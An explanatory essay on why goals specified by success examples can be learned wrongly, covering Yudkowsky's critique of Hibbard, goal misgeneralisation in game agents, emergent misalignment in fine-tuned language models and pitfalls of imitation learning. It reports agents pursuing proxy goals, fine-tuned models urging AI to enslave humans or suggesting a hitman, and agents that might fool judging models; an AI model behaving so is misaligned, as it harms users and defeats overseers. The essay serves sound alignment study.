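A robot given 200 pictures of open drawers as examples of success still has to work out what they have in common that matters. The goal could be to open the drawer, or to have the gripper on the left, where it happened to be in every picture. The best-known argument about this problem began with a proposal to teach machines to recognize human happiness.

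### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

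Hibbard's reasons resemble the case for using success examples. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he compares constraining intelligent machines by laws to defining their behaviour with a fixed set of expert rules, which he thinks won't work. *What is This Thing Called Love?*, which outlines the proposal, adds that the machine should be like a mother who values every child. It should not maximise a single average of happiness or gain anything from killing unhappy people.

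Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the institute that later became MIRI, used the proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence that used that network to define its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that this story needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn the difference. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular kind of network.

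In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell the person from the smiley. Any program can do that by checking whether two images are identical. But Hibbard also needs the AI to *classify* them as he would, with the person as a good example and the smiley as a bad one, and nothing in either image specifies this.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story about the US Army. In the version he told later, researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classifies 100 more photographs correctly but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network has learned to detect the weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days.

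Yudkowsky warned that the parable might not be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects many versions, concludes that the events probably never happened. The story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

Yudkowsky's email adds a variation that works even as a thought experiment. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels, and a slightly different learning algorithm could have given them a tank detector instead.

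### Many concepts fit the same labels

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, set out the argument with a list of labelled training cases and a list of things the AI meets later. The table shows two concepts that fit all the labels:

| | Label in training | Concept 1: smiles on people | Concept 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat and a car | no | no | no |
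| A new smile | none | yes | yes |
| Molecular smileys | none | no | yes |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | none | no | no |

These are only two of a vast number of concepts that fit. We can count them all in a very small case. Suppose a picture records only whether the drawer is open, whether the gripper is on the left and whether the light is on. There are 8 possible pictures and 2⁸, or 256, ways to divide them into successes and failures. Labels for four of the pictures leave 16 of these. Each unlabelled picture is a success under 8 of the remaining concepts and a failure under the other 8, so the labels alone provide no evidence either way.

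Yudkowsky does the same calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 possible images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two classes. Any realistic set of labels would still leave a vast number of those divisions possible.

A learner therefore needs some preference, called its *inductive bias*, among the concepts that fit the examples. It might prefer simple rules, or rules about texture over rules about shape. The bias comes from the learning algorithm and whatever the network learned earlier, so nothing guarantees that the learner will sort new cases the way the designer wants.

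The two concepts may agree on almost everything the designer ever tests. But a capable agent can create cases that no example covered, and it has a reason to look for them if they are an easy way to satisfy the learned concept. Nobody labelled a molecular smiley because none existed, yet an agent with the second concept could make far more of them than it could make smiling people.

New technology has a similar effect on human concepts. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was long disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case played no part in labelling the pictures.

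According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard overlooked this because people settle such borderline cases without noticing that they are using their values. It seems obvious that a molecular smiley is not a smile, so Hibbard expected any intelligent machine to find it obvious too.

The counting argument shows that examples alone guarantee nothing about new cases. But a learner whose bias is close to the designer's could do well with very few examples, so the argument doesn't tell us how often a real learner will get new cases wrong.

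### A correctly learned smile

*Magical Categories* also claims that an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would still have the wrong goal. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start copying them.

This would be reward misspecification, since the designer wanted people to be happy but asked for one of the signs of happiness. More photographs wouldn't help, because the AI would have learned exactly what the photographs showed.

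Hibbard had already changed his proposal by then. The emails of 2006 quote him rejecting the idea of fixing in advance how the AI recognises happiness, because a superintelligence should keep learning this as people change. He also asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version, in which the AI counts dead people as maximally unhappy, gains nothing from merely changing the number of people, gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and models what makes each person happy in the long term.

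Most of these conditions concern the second claim, because they specify what the AI should value about happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed them as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" because the AI would still have to learn from examples what counts as happiness. Hibbard's 2004 version used people's expressions of agreement to correct the AI's definition, and Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things that resemble programmers agreeing.

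The dismissal seems too quick for continual learning, where the designer doesn't have to foresee every case if people can label new ones as they come up. But this works only if the labels arrive before the agent acts on its own answer, and only while people can still correct the agent.

### What language models changed

Critics of *Magical Categories* now have evidence that was unavailable to Hibbard. Neural networks have learned many human concepts from examples, even though the number of rival concepts is as large as ever. That number matters little if networks are much more likely to learn the concepts people use. A current language model answers no when asked whether tiny molecular smileys would satisfy a wish for human happiness. Yudkowsky also ridiculed the idea of teaching a program chess by showing a network winning and losing games, but networks trained on records of games now play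 well.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that knowing a concept differs from being trained to pursue it. A model trained to give answers that people rate highly will describe molecular smileys as bad, because raters prefer that answer. The answer shows that the model can predict human judgements, but not which goal it would pursue if it could make smileys.

Both sides are partly right. *Magical Categories* describes the main difficulty as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", and language models have made that much easier than it seemed in 2008. A designer can now describe a goal in a sentence and rely on a vision-language model's existing concepts, as GoalLadder does. But training still has to select the right concept from all those the model has learned. If people label pictures of happiness and sometimes make mistakes, "whatever looks happy to the people labelling" fits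 their labels better than "happy" does. Even a model that has learned both concepts perfectly could be trained to pursue the wrong one. If the designer instead trains an agent on the model's judgments, the agent may find ways to fool the model.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small networks that learned to play simple video games.

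In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was not pursuing the intended goal.

The training levels varied a great deal, so the agent couldn't have memorised a route, but the coin's position didn't vary. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

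The problem was harder to remove in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with cheese always in the top right-hand corner, and it kept going there after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around that corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide.

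The problem illustrated by the tank story also arose in a real experiment, which used another maze. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which the training reward had not specified.

Agents can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

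A single agent may have more than one wrong goal. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates how well things are going. The critic rated states at the end wall highly, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) likewise found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was often inexplicable.

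All these agents trained on rewards, not success examples, and in CoinRun the reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the designer specifies the right one. So switching from examples to a hand-written reward doesn't remove the problem Yudkowsky described.

But a reward formula has the advantage that it still gives the right answer when the coin moves, so the designer can use it to measure the failure and train the agent further. If the designer has only pictures of success that all show the coin at the end of the level, someone has to notice that the new case is different and decide what to do about it. Methods that first learn a success classifier and then train a policy can also fail at either stage, since both the classifier and the policy have to generalise correctly.

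*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it in those levels. It still averages 9.9 points out of 10, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising *regret*, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, in the worst case instead of on average. The worst case for this agent is a level with the coin elsewhere, where its regret is the full 10 points.

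The paper proves that approximately achieving this objective protects against the failure, while approximately maximising the average score does not if the revealing levels are rare enough. In practice, making 2% of the levels revealing was already enough to help a lot in CoinRun. The remedy also needs a correct reward in the revealing levels, so it can't help with questions like the one about the yellow gem.

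### What a narrow set of examples teaches a language model

Language models are a more direct test of learning from examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, the designer supplies example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. This amounts to minimising KL(target‖agent), where the target is the distribution of the examples.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were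 misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. In Yudkowsky's terms, "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously" both fit all 6,000 examples, and the model learned some of the broader concept. Less capable models hardly showed the effect, so a more capable learner doesn't necessarily learn the narrower concept.

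A model can learn the broader concept from very slight evidence. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. Its answers often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in the same format as the number tasks.

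Other experiments show that different models can learn different things from the same examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) recounts how fine-tuning on archaic bird names gave GPT-4.1 the broad persona of someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in one open-weight model and not significant in another, Qwen3-8B. The paper also reports that diluting such data with clean examples can strengthen its effect, so adding clean examples is not a reliable fix.

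Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the bias inside the model. They recorded its internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. How the model would generalize from the examples was therefore at least partly settled before training on them. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the examples equally well and stayed better aligned.

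The size of these effects is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies use at most about fifty questions, some fewer than ten, and that the results depend on which model judges the answers and what threshold it uses. Some apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. The researchers therefore fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless responses, which showed almost no effect.

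Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A designer who sees only the overall rate therefore doesn't know what the model has learned. Researchers also disagree about why the effect is broad. Some think the examples strengthen a malicious persona the model already contains, while others point to the intent the examples imply or to the training process.

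### The same examples in another context

The best evidence about intent comes from changing the context of the examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it. In one version, described in a summary of the original work titled *Emergent Misalignment*, the user wants the code for a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The responses were the same, but "behave maliciously" no longer explained them well.

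Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a way to choose what a model learns. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers so that every one was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them learns both habits and applies them to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues then added a single instruction to every training example and removed it before testing GPT-4.1:

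| Instruction during training | Behaviour without the instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Spanish, in capitals |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English, often in capitals |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish, without the capitals |

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a habit less surprising. If the instruction says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model doesn't need to change much to produce Spanish answers, so it mainly learns the other habit.

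A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a simple mathematical version, which it presents as a rough approximation. Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait 90% of the time when instructed to, and training with that instruction raises this to 100%. If half of any change carries over to situations without the instruction, the trait becomes only 5 percentage points more common there. Training without the instruction might have raised it from zero to 100%.

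The method also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code or reward hacking. The added sentence worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes too, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those examples aren't harmful, and few designers would have guessed that they could make a model malicious.

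So when someone specifies a goal by examples, the examples are only part of the specification. The designer also has to describe the unwanted trait, at least roughly. In the insecure code experiment, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them failed. A designer can't write such an instruction about a trait they haven't thought of, such as the molecular smiley.

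The model may also still be capable of the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that telling the treated model "You write insecure code" could still trigger broad misalignment, though that sentence had not appeared in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine misalignment to contexts containing an invented word that the model had learned earlier in training. In one setting, the misalignment became tied to the format of the training instructions instead, and adding unrelated instructions in that format to the test questions triggered it.

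### Classifiers that decline to answer

Another remedy is to have the learner stay close to its examples. *Conservative concept*, an article on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and includes far fewer numbers. "Only these four numbers" includes nothing new, so it is useless as a goal. The article recommends rules that are simple but include as few cases as possible.

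The article applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. The designer could add poisoned burritos as negative examples, but an AI that learns to avoid one poison may not avoid another. A conservative learner needs only good burritos that happen not to be poisonous, because a poisoned one is unlike all of them. Given examples of smiles, it would accept only those on real human heads, which rules out the molecular smileys. But it might still use heroin to produce the smiles, so conservatism does little about the second of Yudkowsky's claims.

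*Conservative classifiers* (2015) turns caution into a formula, using the same reasoning as Taylor's quantilisers. The classifier can either judge a case or decline and ask a person. The designer knows only that its mistakes cost at most 1 on average for cases like those in training, and that asking costs k each time. The classifier then judges case x with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; d\,\frac{\text{train}(x)}{\text{test}(x)}\right)$$

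where train(x) is how common the case was in training, test(x) is how common it is expected to be now, and d is a number chosen to make the worst possible average cost as low as possible.

Suppose strange cases made up 0.1% of the training data but now make up half of all cases, and asking a person counts as a loss of 10. If the classifier judged every case, its average loss could be as high as 500, because all its mistakes might be on the strange cases, which are now 500 times as common. Always asking would give an average loss of 10. The best value of d is about 0.5, at which the classifier judges every ordinary case and only one strange case in a thousand. The average loss is then at most about 5.5, but a person has to decide nearly half the cases.

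That is the main drawback of caution, and it can be much worse. *Conservative classifiers* points out that if each case carries a timestamp, every new case is unlike the training data, and the classifier declines almost everything. The method also needs an accurate prediction of the cases to come. The analysis doesn't cover situations in which the classifier's decisions change the cases it meets later, as they would if an agent used them to decide what to make. *Conservative concept* acknowledges that a strong optimiser searching everything the classifier accepts may still find something dangerous.

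Caution also conflicts with some of the reasons for using examples. A robot that has seen pictures of successful reaches for objects of several sizes should recognize success with an object of a new size. A conservative classifier would also discourage the visits to unfamiliar states that MURAL encourages.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent whose designer can set how pessimistic it is. The agent is reluctant to make unprecedented things happen, and its performance approaches at least human level. The more pessimistic it is, the more observations it needs before it starts to act, and the less likely it is to do better than a human.

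## What a target distribution says without its author meaning it

An agent can learn the right concept of success and still do something the designer never wanted, because matching a target distribution also means matching how often each kind of outcome appears in it. Suppose a tidying robot receives photographs of 100 tidy living rooms, and five of them happen to include a broken vase. All 100 are correct examples of success. But as a target distribution, they assign 5% probability to tidy rooms with a broken vase, so a robot that matches the distribution exactly has to leave a broken vase in 5% of its rooms.

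### Unwanted frequencies

Lee and colleagues note that once their method has converged, the agent should visit states in proportion to their probability under the target. This is the method's purpose in exploration. In the living rooms, though, how the robot treats vases then depends on how its own rooms start out. If one room in twenty already has a broken vase, the robot matches the target by leaving the vases alone. If no room has one, it has to break a vase in one room in twenty, and if one room in ten has one, it has to mend half of the broken vases.

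Suppose all the vases start intact and the target distribution has a broken vase in 5% of rooms. A robot that never breaks one has a KL(agent‖target) of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Its KL(target‖agent) is infinite, because the target includes rooms with a broken vase and the robot never produces one. Both divergences fall to zero if the robot breaks 5% of the vases, so training on either one pushes it to break them, and the order changes only how strongly.

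The designer can delete the five photographs or give them less weight. Ke and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for behaviour already known to be wrong, such as hitting obstacles. If each broken vase adds c to KL(agent‖target), the best share of broken vases is

$$\frac{0.05\,e^{-c}}{0.05\,e^{-c} + 0.95}$$

This is 1.9% for c = 1 and 0.26% for c = 3. The designer has to notice the vases before using any of these remedies, and the penalty, like a reward, also needs a number.

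The agent could instead seek the most likely kind of room, just as Nasiriany and colleagues' agent seeks likely states. It would then leave every vase intact. But if 60 of the photographs had shown a broken vase, it would break every vase it found.

Proportions also matter for safety. Lee and colleagues suggest giving dangerous states a small probability, but if that probability is 1%, an agent that matches the target exactly spends 1% of its time in those states. A designer who writes the target by hand can set the probability to zero, but computing the target by exponentiating a finite reward, as Lee and colleagues did, always gives every state a positive probability.

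Exponentiating also makes the proportions hard to judge by eye. In one test, Lee and colleagues wanted a block to spend more time on the left half of a table, so they raised one term of the reward by 0.1 there. If that term had a weight of 20, as in their main experiment, the bonus would make each position on the left e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one on the right. Under that target distribution, the block would be on the left about 88% of the time.

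Even a designer who knows how often each goal comes up may need different proportions in the target. Suppose a robot has to find keys that are in a drawer 90% of the time and in a coat 10% of the time. It searches one place per attempt and doesn't remember earlier attempts. If it searches the drawer with probability p, it needs 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p) attempts on average:

| Share of searches in the drawer | Average number of attempts |
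|---|---|
| 50% (even spread) | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.6 |
| 90% (matches where the keys are) | 2.0 |
| 100% | infinite |

Dividing the search in proportion to the probabilities of where the keys are is no better than dividing it evenly. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives 75% here. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the square-root target minimises an upper bound on the average search time.

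### Missing base rates

An agent doesn't have to copy the proportions of its examples. It can instead estimate how likely each state is to count as success and head for the best ones, as recursive classification does. But examples alone don't provide enough information for this. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{state}) = \frac{p(\text{state} \mid \text{success})\; p(\text{success})}{p(\text{state})}$$

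The examples provide p(state | success), the share of successes that occurred in each state. The overall frequency of success, p(success), is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The examples don't provide p(state), the *base rate*, which is how often the person who collected them was in that state, whether or not the task succeeded there.

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level and a robot that more often uses the shelves near the floor. The numbers here are invented:

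| | High shelf | Low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Person's visits | 1,000 | 200 |
| Success examples | 100 | 100 |
| True success rate | 10% | 50% |
| Robot's visits | 100 | 400 |
| Examples per robot visit | 1 | 0.25 |

The low shelf is five times as good as the high shelf. If the robot assumes that the person visited each shelf as often as the robot did, it concludes that the high shelf is four times as good as the low one. The comparison is off by a factor of 20, even though all 200 examples are genuine successes.

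The same mistake can make broken vases look desirable. Suppose they appear in 5% of the examples but only 1% of the robot's own experience. Dividing the first share by the second gives 5 for rooms with a broken vase and 0.96 for the others, so the robot scores a broken vase about five times higher than an intact one. This gap widens as broken vases become rarer in the robot's experience.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that other methods depend on the person's habits too. The likelihood that Nasiriany and colleagues use as a reward is higher for states the person visited often, regardless of how well those states worked. In the shelf example, the two shelves get the same reward. Fu and colleagues' VICE compares the success examples with other states, and its ratio is correct only if those other states occur as often as they did for the person. Eysenbach and colleagues say that earlier papers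 made this assumption without stating it. They state it for their own algorithm, and report that the algorithm works even in cases that violate the assumption. That may be because most of their tasks had essentially one way to succeed, so there was little to compare.

The direct remedy is to record the person's visits, including failed ones. This makes examples less convenient, because someone who photographs a tidy shelf can't easily say how often they tried each shelf, and pictures from the internet come with no such record.

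### Preparing for the worst case

Eysenbach and colleagues' game against an adversary, mentioned earlier, needs no such record. The adversary picks whichever base rates make the agent look worst, and the agent prepares for them. Let examples(s) be the share of examples in state s and person(s) the person's unknown share of visits. Leaving out the constant p(success), the problem is

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\; \min_{\text{person}}\; \sum_s \text{agent}(s)\, \frac{\text{examples}(s)}{\text{person}(s)}$$

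The adversary wants large values of person(s) where the agent spends its time, since these make the agent's successes look like a small fraction of many visits. But the shares must add up to one, and the adversary does best by making them proportional to √(agent(s) · examples(s)). Substituting this into the sum gives the agent's worst-case score:

$$\left(\sum_s \sqrt{\text{agent}(s)\,\text{examples}(s)}\right)^2$$

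The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√agent(s) − √examples(s))² over all states. This equals 2 minus twice the sum inside the brackets, so raising the worst-case score is the same as lowering the Hellinger distance. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent matches the examples.

On the shelves, where half the examples come from each, the robot could divide its time in several ways:

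| Time on high and low shelf | Worst-case score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 20% and 80% | 0.9 | 42% |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 0% and 100% | 0.5 | 50% |

In the second row, for example, the adversary supposes that the person made a third of their visits to the high shelf. The worst-case robot chooses the even split and succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 10% if it relied on its own visits and 50% if it knew the person's. It also has to keep using the high shelf, however hard that shelf is to reach.

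In return, the policy doesn't depend on any one kind of example. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that it still succeeds even if some examples are mislabelled. But because the worst-case agent matches its examples, it again copies their unwanted frequencies. If 5% of the examples contain broken vases, a robot that breaks 5% of vases has a worst-case score of 1, while one that leaves every vase intact scores 0.95. The intact-vase robot scores lower because the adversary treats breaking vases as a way of succeeding that might be the best one.

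The way a designer collects data may unintentionally determine whether an agent goes to only one group of success states or visits them all. Eysenbach and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simple navigation task with two such groups. When the agent learned from a fixed set of movements spread evenly over the area, it went straight to the nearer group. When it kept collecting new data with its current policy, it visited both, because states it visited often became common in its data, which lowered the classifier's rating of them.

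They also prove that matching the examples exactly is a stable point of this repeated process, but they call the result "quite weak". It doesn't guarantee that training reaches that point. There, the classifier rates all states equally, so every policy looks optimal. The proof also assumes that some policy can match the examples, which is rarely true.

### When no policy can match the target

An agent can match a set of success examples exactly only if it spends every time step in a successful state. The tidying robot can't, because it has to spend time in untidy rooms to tidy them. In Lee and colleagues' test with the block, their agent got about twice as close to the target as soft actor-critic did, but no method matched it.

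If some policy can match the target, it has the lowest possible value of every divergence, so they all agree that it is best. Otherwise, the divergence decides which failure is most acceptable. Suppose the tidying robot has only two routines for dusting around vases, a careful one that breaks none and a clumsy one that breaks half. The target is still 5%:

| | KL(agent‖target) | KL(target‖agent) |
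|---|---|---|
| Careful routine | 0.05 | infinite |
| Clumsy routine | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Minimising KL(target‖agent) selects the clumsy routine. The designer might have put the target first for a sensible reason, such as to keep a guard robot from abandoning one of its doors.

Ke and colleagues calculated such compromises exactly in two small problems. In one, an expert chooses equally between actions a and b and never takes action c. The learner can always choose a, always choose b, or use a mixed policy that sometimes takes c. Minimising KL(agent‖target) selects one of the pure policies, while minimising KL(target‖agent) selects the mixed one, even if it usually takes c. For example, if the mixed policy takes a and b 10% of the time each and c 80% of the time, its KL(target‖agent) is 1.61, but the value for always choosing a is infinite. By the same kind of calculation, minimising the Jensen–Shannon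 divergence selects the mixed policy only if that policy takes c less than half the time.

The other problem is a grid of nine squares in which the centre square is undesirable, like the drivers' obstacle. Of the three divergences, only KL(agent‖target) kept the learner to one of the expert's routes.

Ke and colleagues argue that copying one of the expert's routes is predictable and safe because someone has already demonstrated it. This is a good reason to prefer KL(agent‖target) when every demonstrated route is acceptable, but it doesn't help if the agent settles on the wrong one. If the expert breaks a vase in 5% of the demonstrations and the robot can imitate only those, it will imitate them.

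The designer may not be able to tell how bad the compromise is, because in practice programs estimate the divergence from samples. In the small problems, Ke and colleagues found that estimates of KL(target‖agent) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence were often much lower than the exact values for the policies those divergences favoured. They add that, without further assumptions, no finite number of samples can give a tight upper limit on the true divergence.

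*f-GAIL* (2020) proposes learning the divergence as well. During training, the program searches for the f-divergence that gives the largest difference between the expert and the learner, on the grounds that a larger difference leaves more room for improvement. This may speed up imitation, but the size of a difference doesn't show how much the designer would mind it. For example, leaving out one of the expert's routes and causing a collision could count as equally large differences from the expert's behaviour.

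### Details that came along with the examples

Examples also contain details that have nothing to do with the task. To produce examples of an open drawer, Eysenbach and colleagues placed the robot's gripper on the handle. In their examples for pushing a puck, the gripper is touching the puck, and in those for moving an object into a bin, the gripper is still holding the object. A robot that dropped the object in the bin and withdrew its arm would have completed the task, but the result would look unlike every example. Their scores measured only how far the object had moved towards the centre of the bin, so we can't tell from them whether the agents also copied the position of the gripper.

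Varying the irrelevant detail works for an agent that generalises from the examples, like the one that learned to reach for objects of different sizes, but an agent that matches a distribution may treat the variation as part of its task. Suppose a lamp is on in half of the 100 living rooms. The designer may have meant this to show that the lamp doesn't matter, but in the target distribution the lamp is on half the time. A robot that always leaves it off has a KL(agent‖target) of 0.69, about 14 times the divergence from never breaking a vase.

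These divergences add up when the details are independent. With ten such lamps, a robot that tidies every room but leaves all the lamps off has a divergence of about 6.9. Suppose the designer has smoothed the target so that untidy rooms have a probability of 1%. A robot that leaves every room untidy but sets the ten lamps at random then has a divergence of about 4.6. If the robot can't do both jobs, matching the target favours randomising the lamps over tidying the rooms.

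The usual solution is to match only *goal-relevant features*, the parts of the state that matter for the task. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* includes this choice in its problem statement. The designer specifies how each run produces an observation, such as the position of the robot's hand, and training matches only the distribution of those observations. The demonstrations can then come from tracking a person's hand, even though a person's joints differ from the robot's.

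This solves the problem of the lamps, but someone has to decide what to leave out. If the features omit the vase, the robot no longer has a reason to break it, but has no reason to protect it either. A robot that breaks every vase has a KL(agent‖target) of 3.0 when the target includes vases. When the features omit vases, its divergence is zero, the same as for a robot that breaks none.

The designer can't detect such an omission from the divergence. Ke and colleagues prove that discarding information can never increase an f-divergence, so leaving out a feature never makes the match look worse. If the score improves after the designer changes the features, they may have removed a distraction or something important.

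A program can also learn the features. *Learning from Observation* describes a method by Franzmeyer and co-authors that keeps the features that best distinguish an expert's movements from nearly random ones. This method should ignore lamps that are on half the time in both. But it could well keep whether the gripper is on the drawer handle, because it rarely is in random movement and is in every example. The features that distinguish the examples may not be the ones that made them successful, and the designer also has to choose the comparison data.

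### The same states by different means

Even a perfect match on the right features doesn't determine how the agent behaves. *Learning from Observation* gives the example of an expert that moves clockwise around a circle and an imitator that moves anticlockwise. If the circle has four positions, each agent spends a quarter of its time in each one, so every divergence between their visitation distributions is zero. Rewards that depend only on the state don't determine the direction of movement either.

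The two agents differ in how one state follows another. The clockwise agent goes from position 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, while the anticlockwise agent makes none of those moves. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) therefore trains its discriminator on pairs of successive states instead of single states.

Pairs of photographs could also protect the vases. Suppose the designer photographs each living room before and after someone tidies it. If the five broken vases were already broken, the pairs show broken vases staying broken and intact ones staying intact. A robot that matches how each room changes has no reason to break any. But the designer needs twice as many photographs and can no longer use photographs from people who show only the finished room.

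Recording actions would help even more. *Learning from Observation* cites a proof that, if an agent chooses actions based only on the current state, the share of time it spends on each state-action pair determines its policy. But success examples contain no actions, and a person's actions may have no equivalent for a robot with a different body.

Matching pairs has a similar difficulty, because it assumes that the agent can make the same moves as the expert. *AMP* (2021), which trains simulated characters from recorded motion clips, warns that a human actor's movements may be physically impossible for the character to reproduce. The discriminator still guided a wide range of behaviours effectively. Matching single states is less demanding, and *Learning from Observation* reports that it has worked in practice for agents with different dynamics. The designer therefore has to choose between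 a target that is easier to reach and one that specifies behaviour in more detail.

Another remedy is to weight each demonstration by how closely the agent could follow it. *Learning from Observation* describes a method by Cao and co-authors that first trains a policy to follow the demonstrations as well as the agent's body allows, then uses that policy to score them. This makes the target more achievable, but it also changes how often each behavior appears in it. Suppose 95 people move a vase safely with two hands, and five nudge it with one hand and break it. A one-armed robot can follow only those five, so weighting by feasibility could raise the share of broken vases from 5% to 100%. The designer has to decide when a demonstration is too important to discard, even if the robot can't copy it.

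A target distribution can also leave out the order of events. Some methods compare a robot's run with a demonstration video by *optimal transport*, which pairs up the frames of the two so that the total difference between paired frames is as small as possible. As *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) explains, this calculation doesn't require the pairs to be in order, so a run that reaches all the intermediate goals in reverse can earn the same reward as the correct one. For example, if the demonstration shows a floor being vacuumed and then mopped, a robot that mops first could score just as well.

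Tasks with several stages have a related problem. *Learning from Observation* describes a robot that should pick up a pen and put it in a box. If most of the reward comes from the later stages, the robot may learn to move to the box without the pen. One proposed solution starts with a low discount factor, so that early steps count for more, and raises it as the robot gets further through the demonstration. This requires a separate way to track the robot's progress.

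Matching pairs of consecutive states rules out a simple reversal, but it doesn't fix the order over longer periods. Suppose a guard robot returns to its desk, A, after checking door B or door C. The rounds ABACABAC and ABABACAC contain the same moves: two from A to B, two from B to A, two from A to C and one from C to A. In the second round, the robot doesn't check door C until the sixth step.

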